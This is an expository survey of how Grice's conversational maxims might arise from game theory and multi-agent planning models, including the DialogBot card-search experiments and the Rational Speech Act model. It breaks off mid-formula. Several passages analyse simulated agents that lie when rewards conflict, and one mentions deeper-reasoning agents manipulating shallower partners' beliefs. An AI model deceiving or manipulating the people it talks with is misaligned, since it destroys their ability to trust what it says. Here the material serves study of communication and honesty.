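# Gricean Maxims as Outcomes of Multi-Agent Decision Theory

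## Grice's maxims and the question of where they come from

The Gricean maxims are norms of conversation under which speakers should be truthful, informative enough, relevant and clear. The British philosopher Paul Grice presented them in lectures at Harvard in 1967, as part of an explanation of how people convey more than their words literally mean. He also asked why speakers should follow such norms, but left the question open. Game theorists, linguists and computer scientists have since studied it by building agents that pursue only a score, letting them communicate, and checking whether anything like the maxims appears in their messages.

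### The principle and the four maxims

Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, started by observing that talk is usually, to some degree, a joint effort. People in a conversation recognise a common purpose, or at least a direction they all accept, and at each stage that purpose makes some remarks unsuitable. His cooperative principle is that speakers contribute what the accepted purpose of the talk requires at that point. He placed four headings under this principle, with names borrowed from Kant.

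The maxim of quality is that speakers should not say what they believe to be false or what they lack adequate evidence for. Someone who admits not knowing when the last bus leaves, instead of guessing, follows this maxim. The maxim of quantity is that speakers should give as much information as the exchange needs and no more. A guest looking for the bathroom needs to hear "second door on the left", but does not need a description of the other rooms.

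The maxim of Relation is "be relevant". Davies (2000) gives an example in which one person asks whether there is another pint of milk, and the other replies that he is going to the supermarket in five minutes. The reply does not mention milk, but a listener who assumes it is relevant understands that the milk has run out and that more is on its way. Under the maxim of Manner, speakers should be clear, unambiguous, brief and orderly. A cook who dictates the steps of a recipe in order is following this maxim.

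Grice thought some maxims mattered more than others, since people forgive a long-winded speaker more readily than a liar. He considered leaving the ban on falsehood off the list, because the other maxims seem to operate only when a listener can assume the speaker is obeying it. He also doubted that "no more than is required" needed its own rule, since relevance might already cover it. He conceded that he had written the maxims as if people talked only to exchange information efficiently, when they also talk to influence what others do.

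### How "some" comes to mean "not all"

An implicature is what a speaker conveys beyond the literal meaning. Suppose a parent asks whether the children ate all of the cookies, and the babysitter answers, "They ate some of the cookies." Taken literally, this is true even if the tin is empty, because anyone who eats all of the cookies also eats some of them. The parent nevertheless concludes that there are cookies left. Asher and Lascarides (2013), in *Strategic Conversation*, set out the reasoning for a parallel case about students passing an exam. Applied to the cookies it goes like this:

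1. The babysitter is presumably truthful, so she believes that the children ate at least some.
2. She is presumably cooperating with the question, so she intends her reply to settle whether all of the cookies are gone.
3. "They ate all of the cookies" would have settled it, at no greater length and with more information.
4. Quantity and the aim of answering the question therefore give her no reason to avoid the stronger sentence. The remaining reason is Quality: she does not believe it.
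5. If the parent also assumes that she knows how things stand, it follows that she believes the children did not eat all of them.

The conclusion is only a presumption, and the babysitter can cancel it by adding "in fact, they ate the lot". It also depends on the parent assuming that the babysitter is following the maxims. Without that assumption, the parent would infer only the literal meaning.

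Speakers do not always follow the maxims, and Grice listed four ways they can fail to. A speaker can opt out openly ("my lips are sealed"). A speaker can face a clash between maxims, as when someone answers "somewhere in the South of France" because a more exact address would be a guess. A speaker can also flout a maxim in plain view, like the teacher whose reference for a philosophy post praises only the candidate's English and attendance, and so conveys that the candidate is no good at philosophy. In these three cases the listener can see what is going on. The fourth way is to violate a maxim quietly, which is liable to mislead the listener and is most useful to a speaker out for personal gain.

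### Grice's hope

Grice thought there was an adequate but dull explanation for why listeners assume that speakers will follow the maxims. People learn to talk this way as children and keep the habit, partly because telling the truth is easier than inventing lies. He also wanted to show that the practice is reasonable and that people should not abandon it. For a time he thought of conversation as a kind of contract, like the one between a stranded driver and a passer-by who has started helping him fix the car. He gave up this view because it fits quarrels and letter-writing badly, and because a speaker who is obscure or irrelevant seems to let himself down more than his audience.

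Grice hoped instead to show that anyone who cares about the goals of conversation, such as giving and receiving information or influencing others, has an interest in exchanges that benefit them only if people generally follow the principle and the maxims. Grim (2011), in *Simulating Grice*, a study of very simple simulated agents, quotes this passage from the 1989 reprint and Grice's next remark, "Whether any such conclusion can be reached, I am uncertain."

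Even if the argument succeeded, it would show only that people have an interest in a practice of mostly honest, informative talk, not that each speaker has an interest in being honest on each occasion. A used-car dealer benefits from living among people who generally tell the truth, but also benefits from a well-placed lie about a gearbox. Game theory is useful here because it provides a way to measure the two interests separately.

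### Payoffs, with an example

A payoff is the number that an agent tries to maximise. *Explaining costly religious practices*, a paper on signalling models, uses the word for fitness, utility or any other quantity that predicts what the parties will choose. Researchers call the payoff a reward when an algorithm learns from it. A signalling game has an informed speaker, who sends a message, and an uninformed listener, who acts on it. The speaker's knowledge and the listener's action determine each player's payoff.

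Farrell and Rabin (1996) give an example in *Cheap Talk*. A company called Rayco wants to hire Sally for one of two jobs. She knows whether her ability is high or low, and Rayco considers the two equally likely. In each cell, Sally's payoff comes first and Rayco's second.

| | Rayco gives her the demanding job | Rayco gives her the undemanding job |
|---|---|---|
| Sally's ability is high | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
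| Sally's ability is low | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

Sally's statement about her ability is cheap talk. It does not directly affect payoffs, it binds nobody, and Rayco cannot check it. Suppose that she tells the truth and Rayco believes her. If she lied, she would get the wrong job and a payoff of 0, and if Rayco ignored her, it would sometimes give her the wrong job. Neither gains by changing strategy alone, so this is by definition an equilibrium, and it does not require Sally to care about Rayco's welfare.

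Now suppose that the demanding job is better paid and hard to monitor, so that Sally wants it whatever her ability. In Farrell and Rabin's second table, only the payoffs for a low-ability Sally in the demanding job change, from 0, 0 to 2, 0. She now gets 2 by lying and 1 by telling the truth. Rayco can work this out too, so it ignores what she says and offers the undemanding job, which gives it the higher expected payoff when both abilities are equally likely. Averaged over the two abilities, honest talk that Rayco believed would give Sally 1.5 and Rayco 2. Without it, they get 0.5 and 1.5. The example illustrates the gap in Grice's argument, because both would be better off with honest talk, yet it collapses because a low-ability Sally gains by lying.

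The altered game has mixed motives, meaning that the agents' payoffs partly overlap and partly conflict. In a game with a shared payoff, by contrast, every agent receives the same number from every outcome. Linguists who model implicature usually assume a shared payoff. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Optimality-Theoretic and Game-Theoretic Approaches to Implicature* describes equal payoffs for speaker and hearer as the normal way to build in the cooperative principle.

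The cookie inference follows from arithmetic if the payoff is shared and word meanings are fixed. Both parties receive 1 if the listener guesses the true state and 0 otherwise. A listener who takes words literally is certain on hearing "all", but on hearing "some" has to guess between "some but not all" and "all", with an even chance of being right. A babysitter who found the tin empty therefore does better to say "all", which leaves "some" for the case where cookies remain. A listener who understands this reads "some" as "not all". The encyclopedia gives the same derivation for number words, where "three children came" comes to mean that exactly three came.

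Some cases fall between shared payoffs and outright conflict. Farrell and Rabin adapt a model by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel in which Sally's ability lies on a scale and she wants Rayco to think it is a little higher than it is. Precise claims are not credible, because she would inflate them. Rough claims can still be credible, because claiming the next category up may exaggerate her ability more than she wants. The more her interests diverge from Rayco's, the vaguer her messages have to be, so they first become less informative, though they can still be true.

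### What "emerge" can mean

*Emergence of Gricean Maxims from Multi-Agent Decision Theory* (Vogel, Bodoia and colleagues, 2013) gave this subject its usual wording with its claim that the maxims "emerge", which it based on two simulated agents that search for a card and share one reward. "Emerge" can refer to at least three claims of very different strength.

The weakest claim is that some equilibrium of the game contains talk that fits the maxims, as Sally's honesty does in the first table. This alone establishes little, because the same game has countless other equilibria. Sally could say "swordfish" for high ability and "sauerkraut" for low, provided that Rayco knew the code. There is also always a babbling equilibrium, in which messages carry no information and the listener ignores them. Sally has no reason to make sense if Rayco never listens, and Rayco has no reason to listen if she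 makes no sense.

A stronger claim is that some process leads agents to the maxims. The philosopher David Lewis introduced signalling games in 1969 as part of his theory of convention. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) still describes that theory as arguably the received view. Lewis assumed rational players with common knowledge of their situation. Brian Skyrms later replaced rational choice with natural selection and simple learning, as *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* recounts. In the standard equations, a strategy spreads in proportion to its advantage over the average. According to *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers*, these equations can describe reproduction, imitation of successful agents, or a limiting case of reinforcement learning.

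The process by which agents adopt strategies can decide the outcome even when the payoffs stay the same. Grim placed agents on a grid to play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In any single round of this game, each player does better by defecting, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Conditional cooperation took over the grid when agents copied their most successful neighbour, but unconditional defection did when they copied the most successful agent anywhere on the grid.

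The strongest claim is that talk consistent with the maxims is the only result, or the most likely one. Finding an equilibrium with such talk isn't enough to support this claim, because an equilibrium can be a poor prediction. Farrell and Rabin describe a game in which Sally knows which of two tasks is worth doing, but earns most if Rayco hires her as a manager before she tells. An equilibrium in which she reveals everything exists only if Rayco interprets anything she says, even a refusal to answer, as naming one of the tasks, which Farrell and Rabin rightly call ludicrous. *Maynard Smith revisited* reports a similar result in biology, from a model by Simon Huttegger and Kevin Zollman of animals that signal need to a potential donor. Under some conditions, a mixture of strategies is more likely to evolve than honest signalling.

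### Cooperative talk without cooperative aims

Grice allowed that a speaker can be truthful and informative without being on the listener's side. In his example, two people mending a car share the immediate aim of getting the engine running, but each may be planning to drive off and leave the other stranded.

Asher and Lascarides sharpen the separation by distinguishing three kinds of cooperativity. Basic cooperativity is agreement on what words mean. In Gricean cooperativity, each party adopts the other's conversational goals or explains why not. Rhetorical cooperativity is speaking as a cooperative partner would, whether or not one shares the partner's goals. In one of their examples, Janet's jealous partner Justin asks whether she has been seeing Valentino, and she answers that Valentino has mononucleosis. Her answer is true, but it also conveys "no", which may be false. It conveys this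 even if Justin suspects that she does not want to inform him.

Janet's answer casts doubt on the earlier derivation of "not all", whose second step assumed that the speaker had adopted the questioner's aim. Some Griceans reply that a speaker need only adopt that aim as far as the conversation's purpose requires. Asher and Lascarides answer that this purpose is the questioner's own, so the reply is circular. Either way, listeners evidently still draw implicatures from speakers they distrust, and a speaker with other aims can exploit that.

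A speaker can also be helpful without being honest. A host who hides a drunk guest's car keys and claims not to have seen them is helping the guest by lying. Helpful action in an experiment therefore doesn't prove that the agents speak honestly, and honest speech doesn't prove that they want to help.

### Five questions for any model

Models of this kind differ in so many ways that their results are hard to compare directly. Five questions cover the most important differences.

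1. *Whose payoff does each agent maximise?* A model with one shared payoff has assumed a good part of what Grice wanted to derive. A positive result means more when each agent looks after its own number.
2. *Is lying possible, and does it pay?* Some models of implicature allow speakers only true messages, which, as the Stanford Encyclopedia points out, excludes lying and error from the start. Quality is then a premise. In Sally's first game she can lie and has no reason to; in the altered one she has.
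3. *Do the words have meanings in advance?* Lewis's messages start out empty. Grim's agents, when he tests them for the maxims, already share signals for three colours. A common language also makes babbling less plausible, because listeners start from the usual meaning and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.
4. *Do the parties meet again?* Sally's lie pays because the game ends once she has the job. If Rayco could catch her out and stop believing her, she would have to set her gain against what she stood to lose later.
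5. *Which maxims result?* They need not arrive together, as Sally's vague but honest messages illustrate. Grim and Vogel and colleagues both list Quality, Quantity and Relation among their results, and both lists leave out Manner.

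## Two agents with one reward searching for a card

*Pragmatics in Language Grounding* (2022), a survey of computational work on implied meaning, reports that early attempts to make machines talk cooperatively by programming in Grice's maxims struggled because the maxims are vague and overlap. Vogel and colleagues left the maxims out. They built two agents that look for a playing card in a maze, gave them a small vocabulary and a shared reward, and used a planning algorithm to determine when the agents should speak and what they should say.

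### The game and its vocabulary

The maze comes from the Cards corpus, a collection of 1,266 transcripts of an online game in which pairs of people explored a board and typed messages to each other. The human players had to find six consecutive cards of the same suit. The agents have an easier task, since they only need to both end up on the ace of spades. Each agent knows its own position but not its partner's, and sees the card only when standing on it.

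The agents start with word meanings that Vogel and colleagues took from the human players. An earlier project had translated 599 of the players' statements about their location into short formulae, so that "at the top right of the board" became "top and right". For each formula, Vogel and colleagues counted how often players had used it while standing on each square, and turned the counts into probabilities. "Top" therefore gives a high probability to squares where players often said it and a low one to squares where they rarely did, with no sharp border between them.

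The board has 231 open squares, so two players and a card can be arranged in more than 12 million ways, far too many for the planning algorithms available. The researchers grouped squares that people described in similar terms into 16 regions, which reduced the number of arrangements to 4,096. An agent can travel to a neighbouring region or search the one it is in.

### How one agent decides

The simpler of the two agents, ListenerBot, plans with a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. This is a standard mathematical description of an agent that has to act without seeing the full state of the world. It consists of:

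- a set of states, which for ListenerBot are the possible combinations of its own region and the card's region
- a set of actions, here travelling and searching
- the probability that an action in one state leads to another
- the probability of each observation, such as seeing the card or not seeing it
- a reward for each action in each state
- a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less than earlier ones

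ListenerBot gets a large reward when it is on the card and a small penalty for every other action, so it does best by finding the card quickly.

Because the agent cannot see the state, it works with a belief, which is a list of probabilities with one entry for each state. At the start it knows its own region and gives the card a 1 in 16 chance of being in each region. After taking action *a*, seeing *o* and hearing message *σ*, it calculates its new belief *b′* in each state *s′* from its old belief *b*:

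*b′(s′)* ∝ Ω(*o* | *s′*, *a*) × Pr(*σ* | *s′*) × Σₛ T(*s′* | *a*, *s*) *b(s)*

The first factor is how likely the agent was to see what it saw if *s′* is the true state. The second is how likely it was to hear what it heard. The third is the probability that the world has moved into state *s′*, given what the agent believed before. The agent multiplies the three and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

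An example with invented numbers shows how messages change a listener's beliefs. Suppose the card is equally likely to be in any of four corners, and the listener has a 40% chance of hearing "left" when the card is on the left and a 10% chance when it is on the right. On hearing "left", the listener raises the probability of each left-hand corner from 25% to 40% and lowers that of each right-hand corner to 10%. If the listener then hears "bottom", and that word is equally reliable, the two words together raise the probability of the bottom left corner to 64%.

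A policy is a rule that picks an action for every possible belief. The best policy has the highest expected total of discounted rewards, but computing it exactly is feasible only for very small problems. Vogel and colleagues used Perseus, an approximate method that starts with poor policies and improves them over many rounds.

### Adding a partner

ListenerBot acts on messages but never sends any, and it has no model of its partner. For an agent that talks, the researchers used the decentralised POMDP, or Dec-POMDP, in which two or more agents act at the same time, each receives its own private observations, and the next state depends on all their actions. The agents share one reward function, so *Decoding Communications with Partial Information* (2025) defines the Dec-POMDP as a formal model of a cooperative environment. That paper also describes a variant with communication in which messages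 have no meaning at first, whereas the card-seeking agents used words adopted from people.

Planning well in a Dec-POMDP is hard because an agent has to consider everything its partner may have seen so far to predict the partner's next move. If there are two possible observations at each step, there are 1,024 possible histories after ten steps and more than a quadrillion after fifty. The problem is NEXP-complete, so the worst-case time to solve it grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the problem. Exact solutions are practical only for problems with a handful of states.

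The talking agent, DialogBot, therefore solves a simplified problem. Besides dividing the board into regions, Vogel and colleagues made three approximations:

1. DialogBot assumes that its partner is a ListenerBot, which does not think about DialogBot's beliefs. This cuts off the regress in which each agent reasons about what the other thinks it thinks.
2. DialogBot does not track every history its partner may have had. At each step it considers what the partner might have observed, weights the resulting beliefs by their probability, and keeps only the average.
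3. To predict what the partner will do, DialogBot imagines the partner acting as if it were certain of the state, which is much easier to calculate than the behaviour of an uncertain agent.

This leaves a single-agent POMDP with a larger set of states. Each state combines the actual positions with the partner's beliefs about them.

DialogBot can say "top", "bottom", "left", "right" or "middle". In its calculations, saying one of these words changes only the half of the state that represents the partner's belief. That belief shifts as it did in the four-corner example above, and the shift has value only if it leads the partner to search somewhere better.

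DialogBot receives its large reward when both agents are on the card, and loses some reward whenever it moves or speaks. The reward does not depend on what the partner believes, and it does not favour true messages over false ones or informative messages over useless ones. Any preference for true messages has to come from their effect on where the two agents end up.

### The results of 500 games

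Vogel and colleagues generated 500 random starting positions and tried all three pairings of the agents. A pair succeeded if both agents reached the card within 50 moves. Move counts cover only successful games.

| Pair | Success | Moves |
|---|---|---|
| Two ListenerBots | 84.4% | 19.8 |
| ListenerBot and DialogBot | 87.2% | 17.5 |
| Two DialogBots | 90.6% | 16.6 |

Two DialogBots explored much as two ListenerBots did until one found the card and told the other where it was. The mixed pair did worse because the silent ListenerBot found the card first about half the time, and its discovery did not help DialogBot.

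The researchers call the improvement significant but report no statistical test, so the estimates here are rough ones calculated from the percentages. Two ListenerBots won 422 of the 500 games and two DialogBots won 453, a difference of 6.2 percentage points with a standard error of about 2.1. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 10 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The smaller differences are less certain. The mixed pair's lead of 2.8 points over two ListenerBots is only about 1.3 standard errors, and its deficit of 3.4 points against two DialogBots is about 1.7. These estimates treat the pairings as separate samples. All the pairings played from the same starting positions, so a game-by-game comparison would probably be more precise, but the paper does not give the figures for one, or show how much the number of moves varied.

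The gain is real but modest, at least on the single board the agents played on. Two ListenerBots never exchange a word, so the comparison shows the benefit of talking over silence. This is narrower than the claim in the paper's abstract, which credits the improvement to reasoning about the partner's beliefs and to the Gricean behaviour that results. A simpler agent that always announced the card's location on finding it might have done just as well, though unlike DialogBot it would have had honesty written into it.

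### Which maxims appeared

The evidence on the maxims consists of descriptions of the agents' behavior. In most games, DialogBot searched for the card and reported its location after finding it. Vogel and colleagues count this as Quality because DialogBot reported what it had observed. This behavior fits both parts of Grice's maxim, since DialogBot neither reported what it believed to be false nor guessed.

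Under some of the early policies, the agents lied about where the card was. False reports confused the partner and so lowered the expected reward, and Perseus replaced them with truthful ones as it improved the policies. This is the best evidence in the paper that honesty emerged, because it shows that the agents could lie. The paper does not report how often they lied under the early policies, or whether they ever did under the final ones.

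The researchers also claim that the agents' behavior follows the maxim of Relation and the first half of Quantity, which is to be informative enough. Some early policies failed to report the card, and these too gave way to better ones. When DialogBot found the card in the lower left corner, it alternated between "left" and "bottom" to convey a location for which it had no single word.

They expected their approach to produce Manner and the second half of Quantity (not saying too much), but did not test for either. DialogBot had only five one-word messages, so it could hardly be long-winded or obscure. Testing these maxims would require giving an agent a choice between longer and shorter ways of saying the same thing, and between more and less specific messages.

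### When "top" comes to exclude "top right"

The five words were also too few for implicatures to arise. In a companion paper, *Implicatures and Nested Beliefs in Approximate Decentralized-POMDPs*, Vogel, Potts and Jurafsky (2013) looked for implicatures using the same approximations but more levels of belief.

The first case is a guessing game with three faces. One has only a moustache, one has glasses and a moustache, and one has a hat and glasses. The speaker knows which face is the target and may say "moustache", "glasses" or "hat", and both players are rewarded if the listener picks the right face. A listener who takes words literally can be sure of the target only after hearing "hat". "Glasses" and "moustache" each fit two faces, so on average the pair succeeds two times out of three.

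A listener who thinks about the speaker can do better:

1. A speaker who wants a literal listener to find the face with the hat will say "hat", since that leaves no doubt.
2. "Glasses" therefore does not refer to the face with the hat, and must refer to the one with glasses and a moustache.
3. That leaves "moustache" for the face with only a moustache.

The pair now succeeds every time. The inference from "glasses" to "no hat" has the same form as the one from "some" to "not all", and it follows from the calculation without a rule for implicature. Linguists use similar reasoning in the Rational Speech Act model.

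The second case returns to the maze, with nine expressions that include "top", "top right" and "middle". To avoid building the implicature into the starting meanings, Vogel and colleagues estimated the meaning of "top" from every phrase that contains the word, including "top right". This broad meaning leaves a listener about as uncertain as choosing among 100 equally likely squares would. The researchers then modelled a speaker who finds the card and uses the expression that best fits its location, and a listener who works out where such a speaker must be. For that listener, "top" narrows to the equivalent of about 11 squares and excludes the corners, because a speaker in a corner would have used a more specific phrase such as "top right".

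People also narrow the meaning of "top", though less than the agents do. The researchers found that the distribution for human players' uses of "top" on its own had shifted in the same direction, but by the same measure it was still equivalent to about 53 squares. They acknowledge that their model is idealised, and they compared the two sets of maps without a measure of fit. In this second case they also fixed the speaker's policy in advance, so that it always names its true location as well as it can. They therefore assumed the speaker's honesty, and only the listener's inference emerges from the model.

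### The same choice under a different reward

A board with only two regions makes it easier to see why the speaker does best by telling the truth when the reward is shared, and how much this depends on the sharing. Suppose the speaker is standing on the card in the left region. Its partner thinks left and right are equally likely and believes whatever it hears. When the partner reaches the card, both agents receive 10, minus 1 for each region the partner searched.

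If the speaker says "left", the partner finds the card on the first search and both receive 9. If the speaker says nothing, the partner picks a region at random and needs one or two searches, so both receive 8.5 on average. If the speaker says "right", the partner searches there before trying the left, and both receive 8. The speaker does best by telling the truth, as Sally did in her first game.

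Two more maxims follow from the same arithmetic if speaking slightly reduces the payoff. A remark about the weather would leave the partner guessing, so it would yield slightly less than the 8.5 from staying silent. If the partner is already heading to the left region, the payoff will be 9 without a message, and even the true message would only reduce it. A speaker that maximises its payoff therefore will not repeat what its partner already knows, which is the half of Quantity that could not be tested with DialogBot because its vocabulary was too small.

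In this version, only the prize changes. The first agent to reach the card keeps the whole reward of 10 points, and a coin toss decides who gets it if they arrive together. As before, the speaker has seen that the card is on the left but has not yet picked it up. Both agents choose a region to search at the same moment, and each loses 1 point for its own search. The speaker will search on the left.

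| The speaker says | Shared prize: payoff to each | First finder's prize: speaker | First finder's prize: partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Left" (true) | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| Nothing | 8.5 | 6.5 | 1.5 |
| "Right" (false) | 8 | 9 | −1 |

The speaker now ranks lying above telling the truth because it no longer gains from its partner's success. If it tells the truth, its partner, now a rival, comes to the card and leaves the speaker with half a chance of the prize, while a lie sends the rival away. The speaker is as rational as before and predicts its partner's beliefs in the same way.

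A partner that understood this would ignore the speaker's messages, as Rayco did with Sally. The speaker could then expect 6.5 and the partner 1.5, whatever the speaker said. The two payoffs add up to 8 in every row, so no message could make both agents better off.

### Why the listener believes

The example assumes that the partner believes what it hears, and ListenerBot does too. It treats a message like a sensor reading. The middle factor in its belief update, Pr(*σ* | *s′*), depends on the message and the state of the board but not on what the speaker stands to gain. The meanings behind that factor come from transcripts of people who were helping each other win, so ListenerBot trusts messages as much as they were reliable in those cooperative games.

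DialogBot's honesty therefore rests on two assumptions, that the agents share one reward and that the listener believes every message. The shared reward gives DialogBot a reason to be honest, while the listener's trust lets any message influence it, even a lie. Vogel and colleagues derived truthful, relevant and informative talk from a shared goal. This is a real result, since the reward includes none of those qualities, but it doesn't explain why agents would share a goal in the first place.

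A shared reward may still be a good description of people who are already cooperating. In *The role of joint utility and pragmatic reasoning in cooperative communication*, Yun, Stacy and Gao (2025) studied how people choose ambiguous signals in a cooperative grid game. Their results support the view that people reason about the payoff to the pair.

### Speakers who count only their own payoff

Other researchers had already dropped the assumption that agents share the same goals. Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee (2001), in *Rational Communication in Multi-Agent Environments*, define the value of a message entirely from the speaker's point of view. It is the best payoff the speaker can expect after sending the message minus the best it can expect without sending it. If no message has a value above zero, the speaker should stay silent.

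In their main example, two robots gather information from observation points. One point is worth 2 and the other 4, but the first robot thinks there is only a 10% chance that its partner knows about the better point, because trees probably hide it. Without communication, the first robot does best to go to the better point itself, a longer trip that subtracts 2 and leaves a payoff of 2. If it tells its partner about the point, the partner will go there, and the first robot can go to the nearer point, which subtracts only 1. Its payoff is then 2 + 4 − 1 = 5, so the message is worth 3. By the same method, a remark about the temperature of Alpha Centauri is worth nothing.

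The method also determines when the speaker should stop. Suppose the first robot is 99% sure that its partner can see the better point. Mentioning the point then adds only 0.04 to the expected payoff, so if sending a message reduces the payoff by 0.1, the robot stays silent. If the partner then says that it cannot see through the tree, its statement works as a question, because the same message now adds 2.9 to the expected payoff after the 0.1 deduction, and the first robot sends it.

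These robots are less selfish than the definition allows. They are on a joint mission, so the first robot counts everything that either of them observes as its own gain, and only the travel costs are private. Helpful talk is unsurprising when interests overlap this much. Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee see no guarantee that selfish agents that consider only immediate effects will answer questions, because such agents don't take into account that another agent wants to know something. They suggest that a social convention of answering or the prospect of meeting again could solve this, but they formalize neither. They also assume that agents are truthful when they announce their intentions.

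Gmytrasiewicz (2020), in *How to Do Things with Words*, removed that assumption. He started from the interactive POMDP, in which each agent has its own reward function and beliefs about the world and the other agent. These include beliefs about what the other agent wants, what it knows and what it believes about the first agent, nested to some finite depth. He then added messages and let the agents lie, explicitly dropping Grice's maxim of Quality as a premise.

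The change matters most for the listener. ListenerBot calculates how likely a message is, given where the card is. A listener in this framework calculates how likely a speaker with particular beliefs and rewards would be to send it. Gmytrasiewicz gives the example of a friend, Joe, who reports that it is 45°F outside when you expected about 60. How far you should revise your estimate depends on whether Joe's weather app is set to the right city, and on whether he enjoys sending people out in a heavy coat on a warm day. If you will meet again, Joe also has to consider that you may never believe him again if he lies, which can give you a reason to trust him now. The paper shows how to calculate these effects but leaves a detailed study of deception for later, and its worked example is a cooperative game. It therefore establishes that honesty can result from the calculation instead of being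 assumed, but doesn't show how often it will.

Modelling the speaker gives a listener only limited protection from manipulation. In *ℵ-IPOMDP*, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) consider agents that reason about each other to different depths. An agent can model only partners that reason less deeply than it does, so a deeper partner with conflicting interests can predict its beliefs and manipulate them. They let the shallower agent detect when its partner's behaviour doesn't match its expectations and switch to a policy meant to deter exploitation. This led to fairer outcomes in their two test games, where agents interpreted each other's actions rather than words. DialogBot has the same advantage over ListenerBot, because it models ListenerBot and ListenerBot does not model it back. With separate rewards, nothing in ListenerBot's design would have stopped DialogBot from using this advantage.

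## Shared payoffs that do not guarantee the maxims

DialogBot told the truth because it shared a reward with a partner that believed every message. Linguists who use game theory to explain implicatures also give speaker and listener the same payoff, and they usually forbid the speaker to say anything false. *Gricean equilibria in a general signaling game*, a manuscript by the linguist Keny Chatain, keeps the shared payoff but allows false statements. In some of his cases the maxims still hold, but in others both parties gain when the speaker breaks them.

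### Words as conventions

Lewis regarded word meanings as conventions, which *Pragmatics in Language Grounding* describes as arbitrary but stable solutions to recurring coordination problems. Driving on the left, for example, is stable because anyone who switched sides alone would crash, and arbitrary because everyone could just as well drive on the right. In a signalling game, a code is a convention if it is an equilibrium. Lewis wanted to show that such codes could arise without prior agreement, because an agreement would already require a language, as de Jager and van Rooij point out in *Explaining Quantity Implicatures* (2007).

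A shared payoff does not determine which code people will use. In the cookie game, for example, the babysitter says "some" or "all", and both she and the parent receive 1 if the parent guesses correctly whether any cookies are left. The babysitter has four strategies, because she can use either word in either situation, and the parent also has four, which makes sixteen combinations. Franke (2009), in *Signal to Act*, found that six of these are equilibria when the two situations are equally likely.

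| If cookies are left, she says | If none are left, she says | The parent guesses | Still an equilibrium if she cannot lie? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "some" | "all" | some left after "some", none after "all" | yes |
| "all" | "some" | some left after "all", none after "some" | no |
| "some" | "some" | always that some are left | yes |
| "some" | "some" | always that none are left | yes |
| "all" | "all" | always that some are left | no |
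| "all" | "all" | always that none are left | no |

The top row is English as people use it. Swapping the two words gives a code that works equally well, as "swordfish" and "sauerkraut" did for Sally, so payoffs alone give no reason to prefer English to that code. The other four equilibria are forms of babbling.

Banning false messages eliminates the swapped code but leaves two forms of babbling. Franke also finds the ban unrealistic, since a word's meaning does not stop anyone from uttering it. A fine for false messages would be more plausible. It has the same effect as the ban if it is larger than 1, the value of a correct guess, but a smaller fine leaves the swapped code in place.

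Stricter versions of equilibrium remove one more row, because if lying is impossible, a parent who unexpectedly hears "all" should conclude that the tin is empty rather than keep guessing that cookies are left. None of these versions excludes the equilibrium in which the babysitter always says "some" and the parent always guesses that the tin is empty. This babbling is stable for the same reason as Sally and Rayco's.

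### Reasoning from literal meaning

Franke's own solution leaves the speaker free to say anything and uses literal meaning as the point where reasoning begins. The method, iterated best response, has four steps:

1. A literal listener believes every message and picks at random among the situations in which it would be true.
2. A speaker chooses the message that works best with this listener.
3. A more sophisticated listener interprets messages in the way that works best with this speaker.
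4. The speaker and listener continue to adjust to each other, for as many steps as people can plausibly manage.

The inference from "some" to "not all" needs only the first three steps. The babysitter could lie, but, like DialogBot, she has no reason to, because the payoff is shared and the literal listener believes her. Jäger and Ebert's *Pragmatic Rationalizability* has the same starting point. When interests conflict, further steps can lead the parties away from the literal meaning, so the method also applies to uncooperative talk.

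Franke cites laboratory evidence that people take only a few such steps. In one experiment, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. If all the players were rational and sure of one another's rationality, they would choose 0. Groups playing for the first time usually average between 20 and 30. A player who starts from 50 gets 33 by taking two thirds once and 22 by doing so twice, so the typical player seems to reason one or two steps ahead.

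In *Game theory and scalar implicatures*, Rothschild (2013) instead derives "not all" by elimination, using a method the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls iterated admissibility. Each party keeps only strategies that would be a best choice under some belief that gives every remaining strategy of the other party at least a small chance. Suppose the babysitter can say only true things and the tin is empty. "All" is certain to work, whereas "some" works only if the parent takes it to mean "all". She therefore discards "some" for an empty tin. Once the parent realises this, "some" can only mean that cookies are left.

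This removes the form of babbling that survived every stricter version of equilibrium, because a cautious babysitter can't be certain what the parent will guess. In the outline of an earlier draft, posted on the blog The Grice Club (2011), Rothschild argues that standard equilibrium concepts cannot show that the inference is rational. But his method explains the maxim of Quantity only if false messages are banned, which assumes the maxim of Quality.

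The outline also rejects the proposal to choose the equilibrium in which both parties do best. That proposal is more useful for Manner. "John killed the sheriff" suggests an ordinary killing, while the longer "John caused the sheriff to die" suggests something unusual, perhaps an accident. If longer phrases reduce the payoff, using the short phrase for ordinary killings and the long one for unusual killings is an equilibrium, but so is the reverse. Suppose that nine killings in ten are ordinary and the long phrase subtracts 0.1 from the payoff. The average loss is 0.01 if the long phrase covers the unusual cases and 0.09 if it covers the ordinary ones, so the proposal selects the pattern found in English. Iterated admissibility does not explain this pattern by itself.

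De Jager and van Rooij add that the right implicature depends on how much the speaker is likely to know. Suppose someone asks who went to the party and hears, "John or Mary." A cautious listener infers only that the speaker does not know that both went, while a bolder listener infers that the speaker knows they did not both go. They prove that if every state of knowledge has a non-negligible probability, the cautious reading is an equilibrium and the bold one is not. If speakers are nearly always well informed, only the bold reading is stable.

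They also restrict speakers to saying what they know to be true, but the game with less informed speakers still has many other equilibria, some of them bizarre. To single out the cautious reading, they had to add two conditions. Every interpretation must include the literal meaning, and any interpretation that covers a more informed and a less informed state of knowledge must also cover the states in between.

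### The Rational Speech Act model

The Rational Speech Act model uses the same chain of reasoning but replaces the single best response with probabilities, so better messages are more likely but not certain. This makes the model easier to compare with experiments. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) sets out its three layers. Here *s* is a state of the world, *u* is an utterance, and Truth(*u*, *s*) is 1 if *u* is true in *s* and 0 if it is false.

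- Literal listener: *L*₀(*s* | *u*) ∝ *P*(*s*) × Truth(*u*, *s*)
- Speaker: *S*₁(*u* | *s*) ∝ exp(α × (log *L*₀(*s* | *u*) − *C*(*u*)))
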